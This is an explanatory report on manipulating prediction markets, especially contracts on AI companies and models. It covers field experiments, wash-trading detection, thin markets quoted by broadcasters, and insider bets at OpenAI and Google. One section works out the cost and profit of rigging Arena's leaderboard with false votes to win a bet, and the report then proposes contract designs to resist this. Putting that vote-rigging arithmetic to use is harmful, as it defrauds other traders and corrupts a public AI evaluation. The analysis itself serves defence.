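Early tests mostly supported the optimistic view. In a 1998 study, Colin Camerer placed bets of $500 or $1,000 on randomly chosen racehorses and compared them with similar horses in the same race. He cancelled the bets before the race, about 12 minutes after making them. The effect on the odds seemed to vanish within about 20 minutes, according to *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025). But bettors had seen many races before and probably agreed roughly on each horse's chances, which would have made an unusual price easy to spot.

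Hanson, Oprea and Porter tested manipulation in laboratory markets in 2006. They gave traders private clues about an asset's value and paid some of them extra if the price was high. The traders with this incentive offered more for the asset, but the others adjusted the prices at which they would trade, and the market price remained as accurate as before.

*Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, a later experiment by Oprea, Porter and colleagues, is closer to the problem of false headlines. People who saw only the market price had to forecast the asset's value, while some traders had a reason to mislead them. These traders tried to manipulate the price, but the observers' forecasts were no less accurate.

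Laboratory markets meet the theory's conditions unusually well because the experimenters hand out the information and the asset's value becomes known soon afterward. Rasooly and Rozzi also point out that these studies typically use students and only a few markets.

Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf studied manipulation in real election markets. During the 2000 US presidential campaign, they made 15 bets in two related markets at the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small university-run exchange, and found that the effects on prices didn't last. They also examined a century of earlier betting, including politicians' attempts to make their chances look better by betting on themselves. These historical cases are harder to interpret because nobody knows what the price would have been without the manipulation.

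The motive for moving a price is sometimes documented. Before Berlin's 1999 state election, the local headquarters of the Free Democrats, a small party, emailed members asking them to buy the party's contracts on a market whose prices a newspaper reported daily. The headquarters explained in the email that many citizens took the market for an opinion poll. In October 2012, a large order on the exchange Intrade raised the price of Mitt Romney's contract from just under 41 cents to nearly 49 cents. The price soon fell back, and the trader's identity and motive remain unknown.

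### The Manifold experiment

Rasooly and Rozzi ran a much larger test between December 2023 and May 2024. They randomly divided 817 Manifold markets, many of them about AI, into three groups. In one group they bought "yes" until the price rose five points, in another they bought "no" until it fell five points, and they left the third alone. These trades moved the first two groups' prices ten points further apart. If other traders had fully corrected the prices, this gap would have disappeared.

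| Time after the trades | Remaining gap | Share of the gap corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

Each of these pushes cost no more than 200 units of Manifold's currency, which users could buy at 100 to the dollar. So a manipulator could have moved one of these prices by five points for $2 or less, and more than half of the effect would typically have remained two months later.

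One explanation for why a manipulated price may not recover is that traders learn from it. If people see a price of 55% and have no strong opinion, they may raise their estimates, which gives them less reason to push the price back. In a simulation by Rasooly and Rozzi, the price didn't recover at all when traders based their beliefs entirely on the market. Even when traders ignored the price in forming their beliefs, a small market of 11 traders recovered by only about 40%, because they disagreed and didn't want to risk much money.

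Some markets recovered much better than others. For most features, the researchers compared the markets at or above the median with those below it:

| Feature of the market | Corrected after a week, markets with more of it | Corrected after a week, other markets |
|---|---|---|
| Trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% |
| Same question on Metaculus | 47% | 23% |
| Number of traders | 33% | 17% |
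| Number of comments | 31% | 16% |
| Total trading since the market opened | 31% | 19% |

Only the difference for recent trading was statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and with five comparisons, one such result could be due to chance. But all five differences were in the direction the researchers' model predicted. The evidence was weakest for total trading, which prediction markets often display next to the price. The result for Metaculus makes sense if an outside forecast gives traders a reason to doubt a manipulated price.

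An obvious weakness of the main experiment is that traders had little to gain, since they could give their winnings to charity but couldn't withdraw them. Rasooly and Rozzi therefore repeated it in 110 Manifold markets that used a currency people could exchange for dollars. They moved each price by four points, at an average cost of $15.72. The effect seemed to fade faster than in the main experiment, but some of it remained six days later. Among markets with recent trading, prices recovered at similar rates in the two experiments.

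These markets were still tiny compared with those on Polymarket or Kalshi, so the results can't be applied directly to a market where moving the price takes $30,000. A large market has more professional traders looking for mistakes, but Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that an expensive push could last longer there, because correcting it would take more money and other traders might find it more convincing. Nobody has tested this with a comparable experiment. The researchers also made only one trade per market, while a real manipulator could keep pushing the price.

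### Wash trading and inflated volume

Readers often judge a market by its volume, the total amount people have traded. In wash trading, someone trades with themselves or with partners, which adds to the volume without changing anyone's overall position. If someone sells the same $1,000 of contracts between their own two accounts 100 times, the market's reported volume rises by $100,000.

Wash trading can mislead readers without moving the price, because it makes the price look like the opinion of a large crowd. A manipulator could also push the price in a quiet market and then add false volume to make the new price more believable. The false volume can also attract attention, because Polymarket's home page ranked markets by their volume over the previous 24 hours, according to *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026).

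Most wash traders on Polymarket were probably trying to earn free tokens rather than move prices. Many cryptocurrency companies reward early users with such tokens, and people expected Polymarket to do the same for those who had traded most. Polymarket charged no trading fees and didn't verify identities, so one person could cheaply trade among many accounts.

Two research firms, Chaos Labs and Inca Digital, found signs of heavy wash trading on Polymarket in 2024. Chaos Labs excluded accounts that seemed to be ordinary market makers, who earn money by constantly offering to buy and sell, and looked for others that traded a lot but held few contracts. Fortune (2024) reported that the firm estimated wash trading made up about a third of the volume in the presidential election market.

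Sirolly and colleagues at Columbia University used a method designed to find more elaborate schemes. They gave each account a score for how consistently it closed the positions it opened, then repeatedly averaged that score with the scores of the accounts it traded with. Wash traders trade mostly with each other, so their scores stay high. A market maker also opens and closes positions all day, but its score falls because it trades with ordinary people who hold on to their contracts.

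The method flagged nearly 25% of all Polymarket volume from November 2022 to October 2025, and 14% of the 1.26 million accounts. The flagged share of volume peaked at almost 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and was back at about 20% in early October. It ranged from 3% in cryptocurrency markets to 45% in sports markets. The researchers had no confirmed cases to check the totals against, but they found independent signs, such as direct transfers of money, that many of the flagged accounts belonged together.

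Dubach's figures for early 2026 look much lower. In the typical market, about 1% of volume was suspicious, and the highest share in any market was 22%. But Dubach counted only accounts that traded with themselves and pairs that reversed a trade within about four minutes. This method would miss the large clusters that Sirolly and colleagues found, so comparing the two estimates doesn't show whether wash trading declined.

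Yash Kanoria, one of the Columbia researchers, told Fortune (2025) that wash trading "doesn't add liquidity or information to the market". The same can be true of genuine trades. According to Slashdot's *Over $600 Million In Polymarket Election Trades Took Place After Races Ended* (2026), people traded more than $600 million on Polymarket's election contracts after the races had ended. Those trades increased the markets' volume but can't have improved the forecasts.

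Even when all trades are genuine, the reported volume depends on how a site counts it. By mid-October 2025, traders had exchanged 29.0 billion Polymarket contracts for $15.5 billion. A site that counted each contract as $1, the most it can pay out, would report $29.0 billion, nearly double the amount that changed hands.

### Thin markets in the news

A market is thin when few offers are near the current price, so a small order can move the price a long way. In June 2026, Baird-Remba reported in *Liquidity on Kalshi, Polymarket 'too thin' for institutional use* that trades in Kalshi's and Polymarket's markets on financial events had an outsized effect on prices. Journalists also quote prices from such markets.

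In early 2026, after Matt Mahan, the mayor of San Jose, entered the race for governor of California, one Polymarket account spent more than $44,000 on contracts that he would win. The price rose as high as 96%, though polls had him at about 4%. Other traders gradually brought the price down, but by then the New York Post and the California Post had reported a surge of support for him, according to an article by the Thai news site bangkokbiznews (2026). The trader's motive is undocumented, so the trade may have been a very bad bet rather than an attempt at manipulation.

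The same article describes a CNN segment on who would be the next speaker of the House of Representatives. The segment used a Kalshi market in which people had traded only $16,000 in total. Order books for markets of similar size suggested that a few hundred dollars could move the price by ten percentage points.

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, compared 173.7 million Polymarket trades from 2024 and 2025 with 6,990 news articles. They looked for price changes of at least five points that came with unusually one-sided trading. After such a change, reporters cited a market's odds about a third more often than in its ordinary weeks. This doesn't show that the price changes caused the coverage, since the same event could have led to both. In technology markets, the association was positive in 2024 and slightly negative in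 2025.

The researchers estimated the cost of a five-point move by measuring how much net buying or selling had usually accompanied one. The median was $21,773 across all subjects but only $8,144 for technology. These figures come from the 43% of contracts that showed a clear link between trading and price, so they may not apply to the rest.

Cheap markets rarely made the news. Ibrahim and Zaki sorted markets into five groups by how much trading they had attracted beforehand:

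| | Least prominent fifth | Most prominent fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Typical cost of a five-point move | $5,171 | $56,927 |
| Chance that reporters cite the market within a week | 0.55% | 6.93% |
| Cost divided by chance | about $940,000 | about $820,000 |

The cost divided by the chance of a citation is similar for both groups, and is between $0.7 million and $1.0 million for all five. Ibrahim and Zaki conclude that the main risk is in a few prominent markets, where only people with a lot of money could manipulate the news this way.

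The real cost could be much lower than these outlays, because the manipulator keeps the contracts. Suppose someone pushes a prominent market from 50% to 55%, the price rises evenly as they buy, and 50% was the correct probability. They pay an average of 52.5 cents for contracts worth 50 cents, so they expect to lose about 5% of their outlay, or $2,700. At a 6.93% chance of a citation per attempt, getting one takes about 14 attempts and costs roughly $39,000 in expected losses. A manipulator who also contacts reporters, or pays people to spread the price on social media, might need fewer attempts.

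The conclusion about obscure markets may also be out of date. The study examined written articles and excluded Kalshi, for which it found only 13 usable citations. It therefore provides little evidence about television programs that regularly display Kalshi's prices, as CNN now does. A producer looking for a number on a particular topic may use whatever market exists, even if few people trade on it.

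### Which AI markets deserve trust

Prices are most trustworthy in AI markets that have many active traders, large offers close to the current price and a settlement date within a few weeks. It also helps if people can compare the price with an independent forecast or another exchange. Monthly markets on which company has the best AI model have some of these advantages. They settle quickly, so traders who correct a mistake soon get their money back, and a public leaderboard gives them something to check the price against. (Someone could still manipulate the leaderboard instead of the price. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) documents a similar tactic in markets on asset prices.)

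Small markets on distant events, such as the first general AI system, deserve the least trust. Few people have better information, and those who do may have to wait years to profit from it. Low probabilities in these markets are especially doubtful because correcting them earns little. If an event has a 2% chance of happening but "yes" trades at 6 cents, someone who buys "no" at 94 cents can expect to earn only about 4% in total by the time the market settles.

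There is also reason to be cautious about the market on Anthropic's stock-market valuation, because in November 2026 it had little trading and a wide gap between its buying and selling prices. A reader could reasonably conclude that traders thought the leading outcome was more likely than not, but not that they put its probability at exactly the displayed 65.5%.

A sponsor can make manipulation more expensive by subsidizing liquidity. With the logarithmic rule and b = $10,000, the sponsor of a market that opens at 50% can lose at most 10,000 × ln 2, or $6,931. A false move from 30% to 60% then costs the manipulator an expected $1,838 each time, and informed traders can earn that much by reversing it. On an order-book exchange, the sponsor could instead pay traders to keep large offers near the current price. Subsidies help less when nobody has good information, because they also increase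 the money needed to correct an error.

News organizations could quote a time-averaged price instead of the latest one. If a manipulator moves a price from 30% to 60% for ten minutes, the 24-hour average rises by only 0.2 percentage points. But the average also responds slowly to real news. Twelve hours after news moves the price from 30% to 60%, the average would still be 45%. A daily average wouldn't protect against pushes like those on Manifold, which lasted for weeks.

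Free Systems suggests that exchanges could also use volume-weighted prices, but wash trading makes these easier to manipulate. If people have traded 10,000 contracts at 30 cents, a manipulator could trade another 10,000 with themselves at 60 cents and raise the weighted average to 45 cents. A trading fee would make this more expensive, though it would also discourage honest traders from correcting small pricing errors.

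The simplest improvement would be to show depth beside the price in terms readers can understand, such as the number of dollars needed to move the price by five points. Because a manipulator can post large offers and cancel them before anyone accepts, the figure should be an average over the day. Broadcasters could then refuse to quote any market below a certain depth, as Free Systems recommends. Ibrahim and Zaki suggest that journalists treat a price more like a source and report the exchange, the exact question, the time and the recent volume. The most informative detail about the market CNN used would have been that a few hundred dollars might change the odds by ten points.

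## When a leaderboard decides who is paid

Some prediction markets pay according to a leaderboard, so a trader who can change the leaderboard doesn't need to predict anything. A contract's settlement source is the page, body or procedure that determines which side is paid. For Polymarket's contracts on the best AI model, the settlement source is Arena.

### What the contracts say

Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* gives the rules for one of these contracts. Polymarket will check Arena's text leaderboard at noon Eastern time on December 31, with style control (Arena's correction for length and formatting) switched off. The company with the highest-ranked model wins. If models tie on rank, the higher score wins, "including any underlying, unrounded, granular values". If the scores also tie, the company whose name comes first alphabetically wins.

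Other Polymarket contracts have used different rules. The contract in Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of October?*, from 2025, went by score instead of rank and settled ties alphabetically, which would have favored Anthropic over Google. The one in Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has top AI model end of June?*, from 2026, used rank with style control on. That setting can move a model several places, as it did with Meta's experimental Maverick, and so change the winner. Two contracts with almost the same title could therefore resolve to different companies on the same day.

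Even when the result goes by rank, a lead of a hundredth of a point is enough to decide which company is paid. Arena treats models as tied when their scores are within the margin of error. In mid-November 2026, for example, IT之家 reported that Gemini 4 Carbon, with 1526 points, and Gemini 4 Argon, with 1522, counted as joint first. But the model with the highest score is always among those tied for first, and the tie-break then selects it.

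Kalshi's *TOPMODEL* sets the terms of a contract on individual models, which also uses Arena's rank and then its score. Kalshi checks the table at 10 a.m. Eastern time, so if Arena published an update at 11, the two exchanges could pay out on different winners. Contracts on individual models are easier to rig than contracts on companies. The two models that were four points apart in November were both Google's, so reversing their order would have changed the winning model but not the winning company.

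Kalshi's contract on LiveBench pays out according to which company's model has the highest average coding score. Under Kalshi's *CODINGMODEL*, companies that tie for first split the $1 payout. In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led OpenAI's best model by 85.99 to 83.94, according to 商傳媒. LiveBench has no public voting, so to change this result an outsider would have to enter a model that scored higher, perhaps by training it on the test questions.

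That is possible for a smaller company. Abacus.AI was in fifth place with 82.47, using a version of the Chinese model Kimi K3 that it had trained further. Kalshi had listed contracts on nine companies, not including Abacus.AI. If an unlisted company finishes first, the "yes" contracts on all nine pay nothing, and anyone who bet against the favorite wins. A panel of eight experts put the chance of this at 9.5%.

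Polymarket has handled late arrivals in other ways. In Accrue's *Best AI model on May 8 style control off*, any model missing from the original list counts as "Other". A contract for December 2025 referred to "Company B" and let Polymarket substitute another company's name later. Polymarket Explorer's *Will Mistral AI have the top AI model on December 31* lists that contract under Mistral AI.

### How much money is involved

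The figures in the table come from Polymarket Explorer, Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* and Orrery's *Will any AI model reach 1600 Coding Arena Score*.

| Polymarket contract | Total trading | Traders |
|---|---|---|
| Company with the top model, end of June 2026 | $1 million | 1,747 |
| Mistral AI has the top model, December 31, 2025 | $447,000 | 531 |
| OpenAI has the best model, end of April 2026 | $225,600 | not given |
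| Anthropic has the best model, end of April 2026 | $137,900 | not given |
| Any model reaches a set Arena score in 2026 (five contracts) | $95,000 | not given |
| Company with the best model, end of 2026 (early figure) | $10,000 | 89 |

Kalshi has attracted more money. Its contract on which company will have the best AI at the end of 2026 had passed $8.72 million by August 14, according to *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (Celtic, 2026).

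Total trading volume is a poor guide to what an attacker could win, because the attacker needs offers from other traders, and these can be scarce. People traded more than $100,000 on Baidu having the best model in April 2026, although the price had fallen to about zero. The five contracts on Arena scores had $17,000 of liquidity, and only $38 had changed hands in the previous day. On April 25, Orrery's *Will any AI model reach 1560 Coding Arena Score* showed $7,000 of offers on a similar contract.

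Even so, these contracts give people outside the AI industry a reason to rig votes. Someone who doesn't care which company leads can buy contracts on an unlikely winner, then try to make it win. Other traders can profit from correcting a false price, but they can't protect the market by betting against the attacker, because the attacker's contracts pay out if the rigged votes put that company first.

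### A break-even case

Suppose that one company's best model leads its closest rival from another company by 14 points, the gap between first and third place on Arena in late November 2026. Both models are new and have 4,262 votes, as Gemini 4 Carbon did. An attacker bets against the leading company at an average price of 30 cents, then casts false votes for the rival. (A bet against Google would have cost about that much in October 2026, by the prices 吳 reported.)

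Between closely matched models, 14 points is about two percentage points of win rate, which would take about 180 extra wins. If the rival appears in one battle out of 150, the attacker has to submit 27,000 prompts. The cost formula from *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* then gives the price of the attack, using the same prices and limit of 50 prompts per account as the earlier example.

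The attack could fail, because honest votes might widen the gap or a third company might release a better model. Suppose it has a 60% chance of success. Each contract is then worth 60 cents on average, twice what the attacker paid, so

expected profit = amount bet − cost of the attack

| Arena's defenses | Cost of the attack | Profit on a $2,000 bet | Profit on a $10,000 bet | Profit on a $50,000 bet |
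|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email login | $710 | $1,290 | $9,290 | $49,290 |
| Phone login and CAPTCHAs | $3,194 | −$1,194 | $6,806 | $46,806 |
| The same, with a filter that removes 90% of false votes | $27,980 | −$25,980 | −$17,980 | $22,020 |

Filtering out false votes has the largest effect. The attacker needs ten times as many accounts and prompts to get the same number of votes past the filter. Phone checks alone would stop only people who can't bet more than about $3,000. Arena hasn't published what share of false votes it catches, so outsiders can't tell which row is closest to reality.

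The attacker's profit depends almost as much on the size of the market. In a thin market, a $50,000 order would push the price far above 30 cents, and the attacker would run out of cheap contracts. More liquidity therefore makes rigging the leaderboard more profitable, even though it makes the price harder to manipulate.

These figures are rough. They leave out votes for the wrong model and the risk of prosecution, both of which make the attack less attractive. They also leave out the savings from voting against the rival's competitors.

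There is no publicly confirmed case of someone rigging Arena to win a bet. The closest is an anonymous forum user's unverified claim to have done so. There also seems to be no documented AI contract whose outcome depended on a change in a leaderboard's method, a late model listing or a disputed rule.

### Five-minute bets on Bitcoin

Economists at Stanford University and Singapore Management University have measured this kind of manipulation in another market. Their paper, *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, studies a Polymarket contract that pays a dollar if Bitcoin ends a five-minute period at or above its starting price. A trader could buy the contract, then buy Bitcoin itself in the last few seconds to push its price to the starting price or higher.

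The market for these bets is much smaller than the Bitcoin market that determines their outcome. In a typical five minutes, people traded about 105,000 contracts, each worth at most a dollar, while $3.15 million of Bitcoin traded on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. But a manipulator only needed to move Bitcoin's price by a few hundredths of a percent for a moment.

The researchers divided each period into 30 ten-second intervals and compared Binance trading before and after Polymarket launched the contract in February 2026. After the launch, one-sided trading in the last ten seconds rose by 50% relative to the rest of the period. The increase was almost four times as large when the bet was still nearly even, which is when a small push is most useful. In those cases, about a quarter of the final price change reversed within ten seconds, whereas a change caused by real news should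 have lasted.

In the 10% of periods with the most unusual bursts of trading at the end, a side with at least a 90% chance of winning lost 34% of the time when the burst went against it, compared with 1% in normal periods. This doesn't prove manipulation by itself, because a large honest trade could also change the result. The timing of the bursts and the reversals are better evidence.

The researchers identified 821 accounts as likely manipulators. In the suspicious periods over two months, these accounts made $8.2 million while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million. The rest of the time, the accounts roughly broke even. Some of the $8.2 million was probably luck, because the researchers had selected accounts that made at least $2,000 in the suspicious periods.

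They recommend longer contracts and an averaged settlement price. Over a longer period, Bitcoin is more likely to move well away from its starting price, so a late push is less likely to change the outcome. On Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract, the increase in late trading was only 7%, and the researchers found no sign that prices reversed afterward.

Polymarket tried the second remedy a few weeks after the paper's first version appeared. On August 14, 2026, it began settling the five-minute contract on the average price over 60 seconds, so a ten-second push moved the result only a sixth as far. Before the change, when a burst went against a side with at least a 90% chance of winning, that side lost 27% of the time. Afterward, it lost 2.5% of the time, close to the normal rate of 2.0%.

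Profits also fell for 921 accounts suspected of manipulation. They made $7.4 million in suspicious periods during the 79 days before the change, but only $8,000 in the 79 days from August 14. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because the researchers had chosen the accounts for their earlier winnings. The drop in overturned results doesn't have this selection problem, and is strong evidence that averaging worked.

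### When token holders decide

Even if a contract names Arena as its source, somebody has to report what the leaderboard shows. Polymarket usually relies on UMA, a system run by holders of a cryptocurrency token of the same name. Someone proposes an answer and puts up a deposit, which they can lose if the answer is wrong. If nobody objects within a set time, the answer stands. If a dispute continues, it goes to a vote, and people who have committed more tokens have more votes. Those on the losing side lose a small part of their tokens, so voters have a reason to choose the answer they expect others to choose, even if they think it is wrong.

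In March 2025, a dispute arose over a $7 million Polymarket contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April. The two countries hadn't signed a deal, but the token holders voted "yes". Critics traced about 5 million tokens, or a quarter of the votes, to one holder with three accounts. Polymarket acknowledged that the result contradicted its users' expectations and its own guidance, but refused refunds because it didn't consider this a market failure. A quarter of the votes isn't enough to win, so other holders must also have voted "yes", some perhaps because they expected it to win.

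DL News' *Suspicious Polymarket activity triggers furore* reports broader accusations by bettors that some traders were manipulating outcomes on Polymarket. The accused denied this.

A leaderboard contract should be harder to settle falsely, because anyone can save a copy of the table. But if the leaderboard's site is offline at the deadline, Polymarket's rules keep the market open and use the first table available after the site returns. The delay could help someone whose false votes weren't yet in the ranking.

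Kalshi settles disputes itself instead of using a token vote. Its contract terms let it review an outcome at its own discretion and decide the payouts if the source gives no clear answer. This prevents large token holders from swaying the result, but traders then depend on how one company reads its rules. Steptoe's *It's Not on the House* describes a dispute over whether the rapper Cardi B had "performed" at the 2026 Super Bowl when she danced and mouthed lyrics during another artist's show. Polymarket paid "yes". Kalshi, where traders had exchanged more than $47.3 million on the question, decided that the outcome was ambiguous and paid both sides at the last traded price.

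### Designing a safer contract

US law requires exchanges such as Kalshi to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". Averaging, which the Bitcoin study suggests is an easy way to meet that standard, would work less well for Arena. A push to Bitcoin's price fades within seconds, whereas a false vote stays in a model's score until Arena removes it. If a contract used the average score over a week, an attacker could still shift that average by casting the same votes a week earlier.

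Averaging would still give Arena more time to find the false votes, and honest votes would dilute them. In the break-even case, 4,000 more honest votes for the rival would shrink the attacker's 14-point gain to about seven. But a model released near the deadline might lead the table on the final day and still lose on the weekly average.

Making the contract longer would help even less. Bitcoin's price can drift far from where it started, but AI companies keep catching up with each other. A year-long contract can still end with two models a few points apart.

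Settling a contract on several leaderboards would force an attacker to rig more than one. Combining sources didn't protect the Bitcoin contract, whose settlement price drew on many exchanges, because traders quickly bring prices on different exchanges into line. A change on one leaderboard doesn't spread to others in this way, so combining them should work better. However, leaderboards often have different leaders. Google led Arena in November 2026, but its best model had been only sixteenth on LiveBench's coding average in August. A contract that required the same company to lead both might often have no winner.

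A contract could also require a minimum lead, for example by paying in full only if the winner is at least 20 points ahead and otherwise splitting the dollar between the top two companies. The attacker in the break-even case would then have to move the rival from 14 points behind to 20 ahead, which would take about 460 votes instead of 180. The attacker would gain only 50 cents per contract, because the rival would have received half the dollar anyway. But this rule would create a new dividing line, since a company 20 points behind would get nothing and one 19 points behind would get 50 cents.

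A gradual payout would avoid this problem. A contract on a company could pay nothing if the company is 20 points behind its strongest competitor, 50 cents if they are level, and a dollar if it is 20 points ahead, with the payout rising evenly in between. Moving a model from 14 points behind to level would then add 35 cents to each contract's payout instead of a dollar. However, readers could no longer interpret the price as the probability of finishing first.

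Fixing the scoring method in a contract's rules would protect against changes that have nothing to do with the models. This matters most for contracts on whether any model will reach a particular Arena score. Adding 50 points to every model's score would leave the predicted win rates the same but could push several models over the threshold. The rules could specify the formula and the style setting and, if Arena changes the method, use the last table produced under the old one. This would fail if Arena stopped publishing the old version long before the deadline.

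Limiting how much each person can bet would reduce an attacker's profit, but the limit has to be low. Kalshi's terms for both of its leaderboard contracts set a "position accountability level" of $25,000 per person on each outcome. An exchange can typically ask a trader who reaches such a level to explain or reduce the position, but the level isn't an automatic cap. In the break-even case, a $25,000 bet would make an expected profit of nearly $22,000 with phone checks and CAPTCHAs in place. A $2,000 cap would make the attack unprofitable, but it would also stop informed traders from betting enough to correct a wrong price. Someone with several accounts could evade the cap unless the exchange checked identities.

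Any contract could also benefit from a named arbiter with the power to reject a rigged ranking. Under Kalshi's current terms for both contracts, changes to the leaderboard after the deadline don't count. If Arena removed thousands of false votes the next morning, Kalshi would still have to pay the attacker's side, unless it used its general power to review the outcome. A better rule would be to wait a week, then use the ranking for the original date, recalculated without any votes Arena had since rejected. Traders would have to wait longer for their money, and Arena would have to publish the corrected table. But the delay would give Arena time to find false votes before anyone gets paid for them, which is the defense that matters most in the break-even case.

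## Trading by people who know or decide the outcome

Some traders already know how a contract will pay out, or can decide it themselves, so they don't need to push the price or rig a leaderboard. In AI markets, most of them work for the companies that others are betting on.

### Four cases from AI companies

In the days before OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, 2025, several Polymarket accounts bet that the company would release a new language model by December 13. Four of them together made more than $13,000, according to The Information, a technology news site. Because that averages about $3,250 per account, Kubinec doubted that anyone at OpenAI would risk their job for it. Insider trading is suspected but not proven, since an outsider who expected a release before the holidays could have made the same bet.

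Unusual Whales, a financial data platform, searched for such trades more widely. It found 77 positions that suggested inside knowledge of OpenAI, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, which draws on a report in Wired. The positions were spread across 60 cryptocurrency wallets, so at least 43 of the wallets had only one each. They included bets on the release dates of GPT-5 and Sora, OpenAI's video generator.

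The most striking group of wallets bet on the launch date of OpenAI's web browser in 2025. The 13 wallets had no earlier activity, were all opened within 40 hours of the public unveiling, and bet a total of $309,486, or about $23,800 each. Thirteen strangers would rarely do this independently, so the evidence is stronger than for GPT-5.2. It is still circumstantial, because one rich gambler who had seen a leak could have controlled all 13.

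In early 2026, an internal investigation at OpenAI concluded that an employee had "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets", and the company dismissed them. This is the best evidence of insider trading on an AI company's plans, because OpenAI could check its own records. Gizmodo's account gives no name, contract or sum, so outsiders can't connect the dismissal to any of the flagged wallets. The case weakens Kubinec's argument, since at least one person at OpenAI apparently took the risk.

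The largest case involves an AI company but not an AI product. In May 2026, federal prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, with using confidential data to bet on "Year in Search", Google's annual list of trending searches. According to *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, he risked $2,754,092 on Polymarket between October 15 and December 4, 2025, and made about $1.2 million. One winning bet was that the singer d4vd would be the year's most-searched person. The market gave this a "near-zero probability" at the time, according to the complaint quoted in ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information* (2026).

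These are allegations, but prosecutors have Google's records as well as the trades. Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court in September to dismiss the charges, mostly on legal grounds. They did not outright deny that he made money from internal information, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

### Why a flagged wallet proves little

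Polymarket's trades appear on a public blockchain, so anyone can study a wallet's history without knowing who owns it. A new wallet that makes one large bet shortly before an announcement looks suspicious, and several that do so together look more suspicious. Transfers between the wallets can suggest that they share an owner.

Even an accurate filter will mostly flag innocent people if insiders are rare. Suppose 5,000 accounts bet on a product launch, and ten of them belong to insiders. A filter that catches eight of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the others will flag about 58 accounts, about 50 of them innocent. A flagged account would then have about a 14% chance of belonging to an insider.

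Searching for suspicious accounts after the event makes the pattern look stronger than it is. If 60 new accounts each pick one of six possible launch weeks at random, about ten will pick the right one. An analyst who looks only at the winners will find ten new accounts that all bet on the right week, and won't see the 50 or so that guessed wrong.

In November 2026, the New York Times reported that Vanderbilt University researchers had flagged a trader's large bets on the Senate races in Nebraska and Michigan, placed before the release of polls that favored the same candidates. Abrams (2026), in *Onchain data casts doubt on insider-trading theory*, examined the trader's linked wallets and found many similar speculative bets. The trader may also have bet $153,000 on Nebraska ten minutes after the Nebraska poll came out, and held the position until Election Day instead of selling once the polls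 had moved the price. Two experts who reviewed these findings said they didn't strongly suggest foul play. An insider could also have traded this way, but the flagged bets look much less unusual alongside the trader's other bets.

Proving that a flagged trader used inside information requires evidence of what the trader knew. Online observers suspected the Google account, known as AlphaRaccoon, months before the charges. Using access records that only Google could supply, prosecutors could add that its owner had opened the confidential search data at least twice and traded shortly afterward, according to Sidley's *Prediction Market “Insider Trading” Revisited* (2026).

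Kalshi knows its customers' names, so it can start with who they are. Its head of enforcement told ABC News, in *'Survival is at stake'* (2026), that the company compares the names with employment records, social media and lists of paid campaign staff. Kalshi opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and even more in the first quarter of 2026. These figures measure its enforcement effort, not how many of its suspects are insiders.

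Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, argues that transparent trading helps expose insiders, as Stephanie (2026) reports in *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading*. It probably does expose careless ones, but a careful insider could use an old account, bet small amounts over several weeks and place a few losing bets on other subjects. Known cases may therefore be a poor guide to how common insider trading is.

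### Changing the release date

An employee who knows a release date can profit only if the market has it wrong, but one who can also change the date can profit even when the market is right, by betting against it and then moving the date.

Suppose a company plans to release a model on December 12, and a contract on its release by December 13 trades at 90 cents. An engineer buys 5,000 "no" contracts at 10 cents each, for $500, then reports a fault that takes two days to investigate. The release slips to December 14, and the engineer collects $5,000. The 90% price was a good estimate given the company's original plan, but it turned out wrong because the bet gave the engineer a reason to delay the release.

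Delaying a release is usually easier than bringing it forward, since one person can cause a delay by raising a problem, but many people have to finish the work. Bets against a release therefore deserve more suspicion of interference than bets on one. The four GPT-5.2 accounts bet on a release, which fits advance knowledge better than interference. Such a bet can still do harm, because it gives an employee who places it a reason to argue for shortening the final safety tests.

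A company with a finished model can enter it on Arena in late December or wait until January, and that choice may decide the outcome of a year-end contract on which company leads the leaderboard. A manager who had bet on the contract could time the entry to suit the bet. Arena's defenses against false votes would not prevent this, because every vote would be genuine.

Employees who have no say over when a model is released may still know more than other traders. Someone who has seen a model score 20 points above the current leader in private testing on Arena has good reason to expect it to rank first after its release, unless a competitor releases a better one first.

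The clearest examples of people betting on outcomes they can affect come from politics. Kalshi suspended Mark Moran, a candidate for the US Senate, after he traded on contracts tied to his own campaign. He sued for $15 million, and Kalshi asked the court to dismiss the case on November 30, 2026 (Curcio, 2026, *Kalshi Seeks Dismissal of $15 Million Lawsuit Over Election Bets*). A candidate can easily lose on purpose, even without being able to guarantee a win. An AI company's staff have similar influence over a release date.

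Spagnuolo seems to have known the results without controlling them. Prosecutors say he first bet that the rapper Kendrick Lamar would top the list, then switched to d4vd after Google's internal data changed. He wouldn't have needed to switch if he could have edited the list.

### Whether insiders make prices more accurate

Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, used to defend insiders openly. He told Axios in 2025 that the site "creates this financial incentive to divulge information to the market". On this view, readers who want to know when a model will be released don't care whether the answer comes from an analyst or an employee.

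The Google case gives this argument some support. Before Spagnuolo's bet, the crowd wrongly thought d4vd had almost no chance. But while Spagnuolo was still buying, he benefited from the price staying wrong. Insiders make the most money by revealing as little as they can, so the market price may reflect much less than they know.

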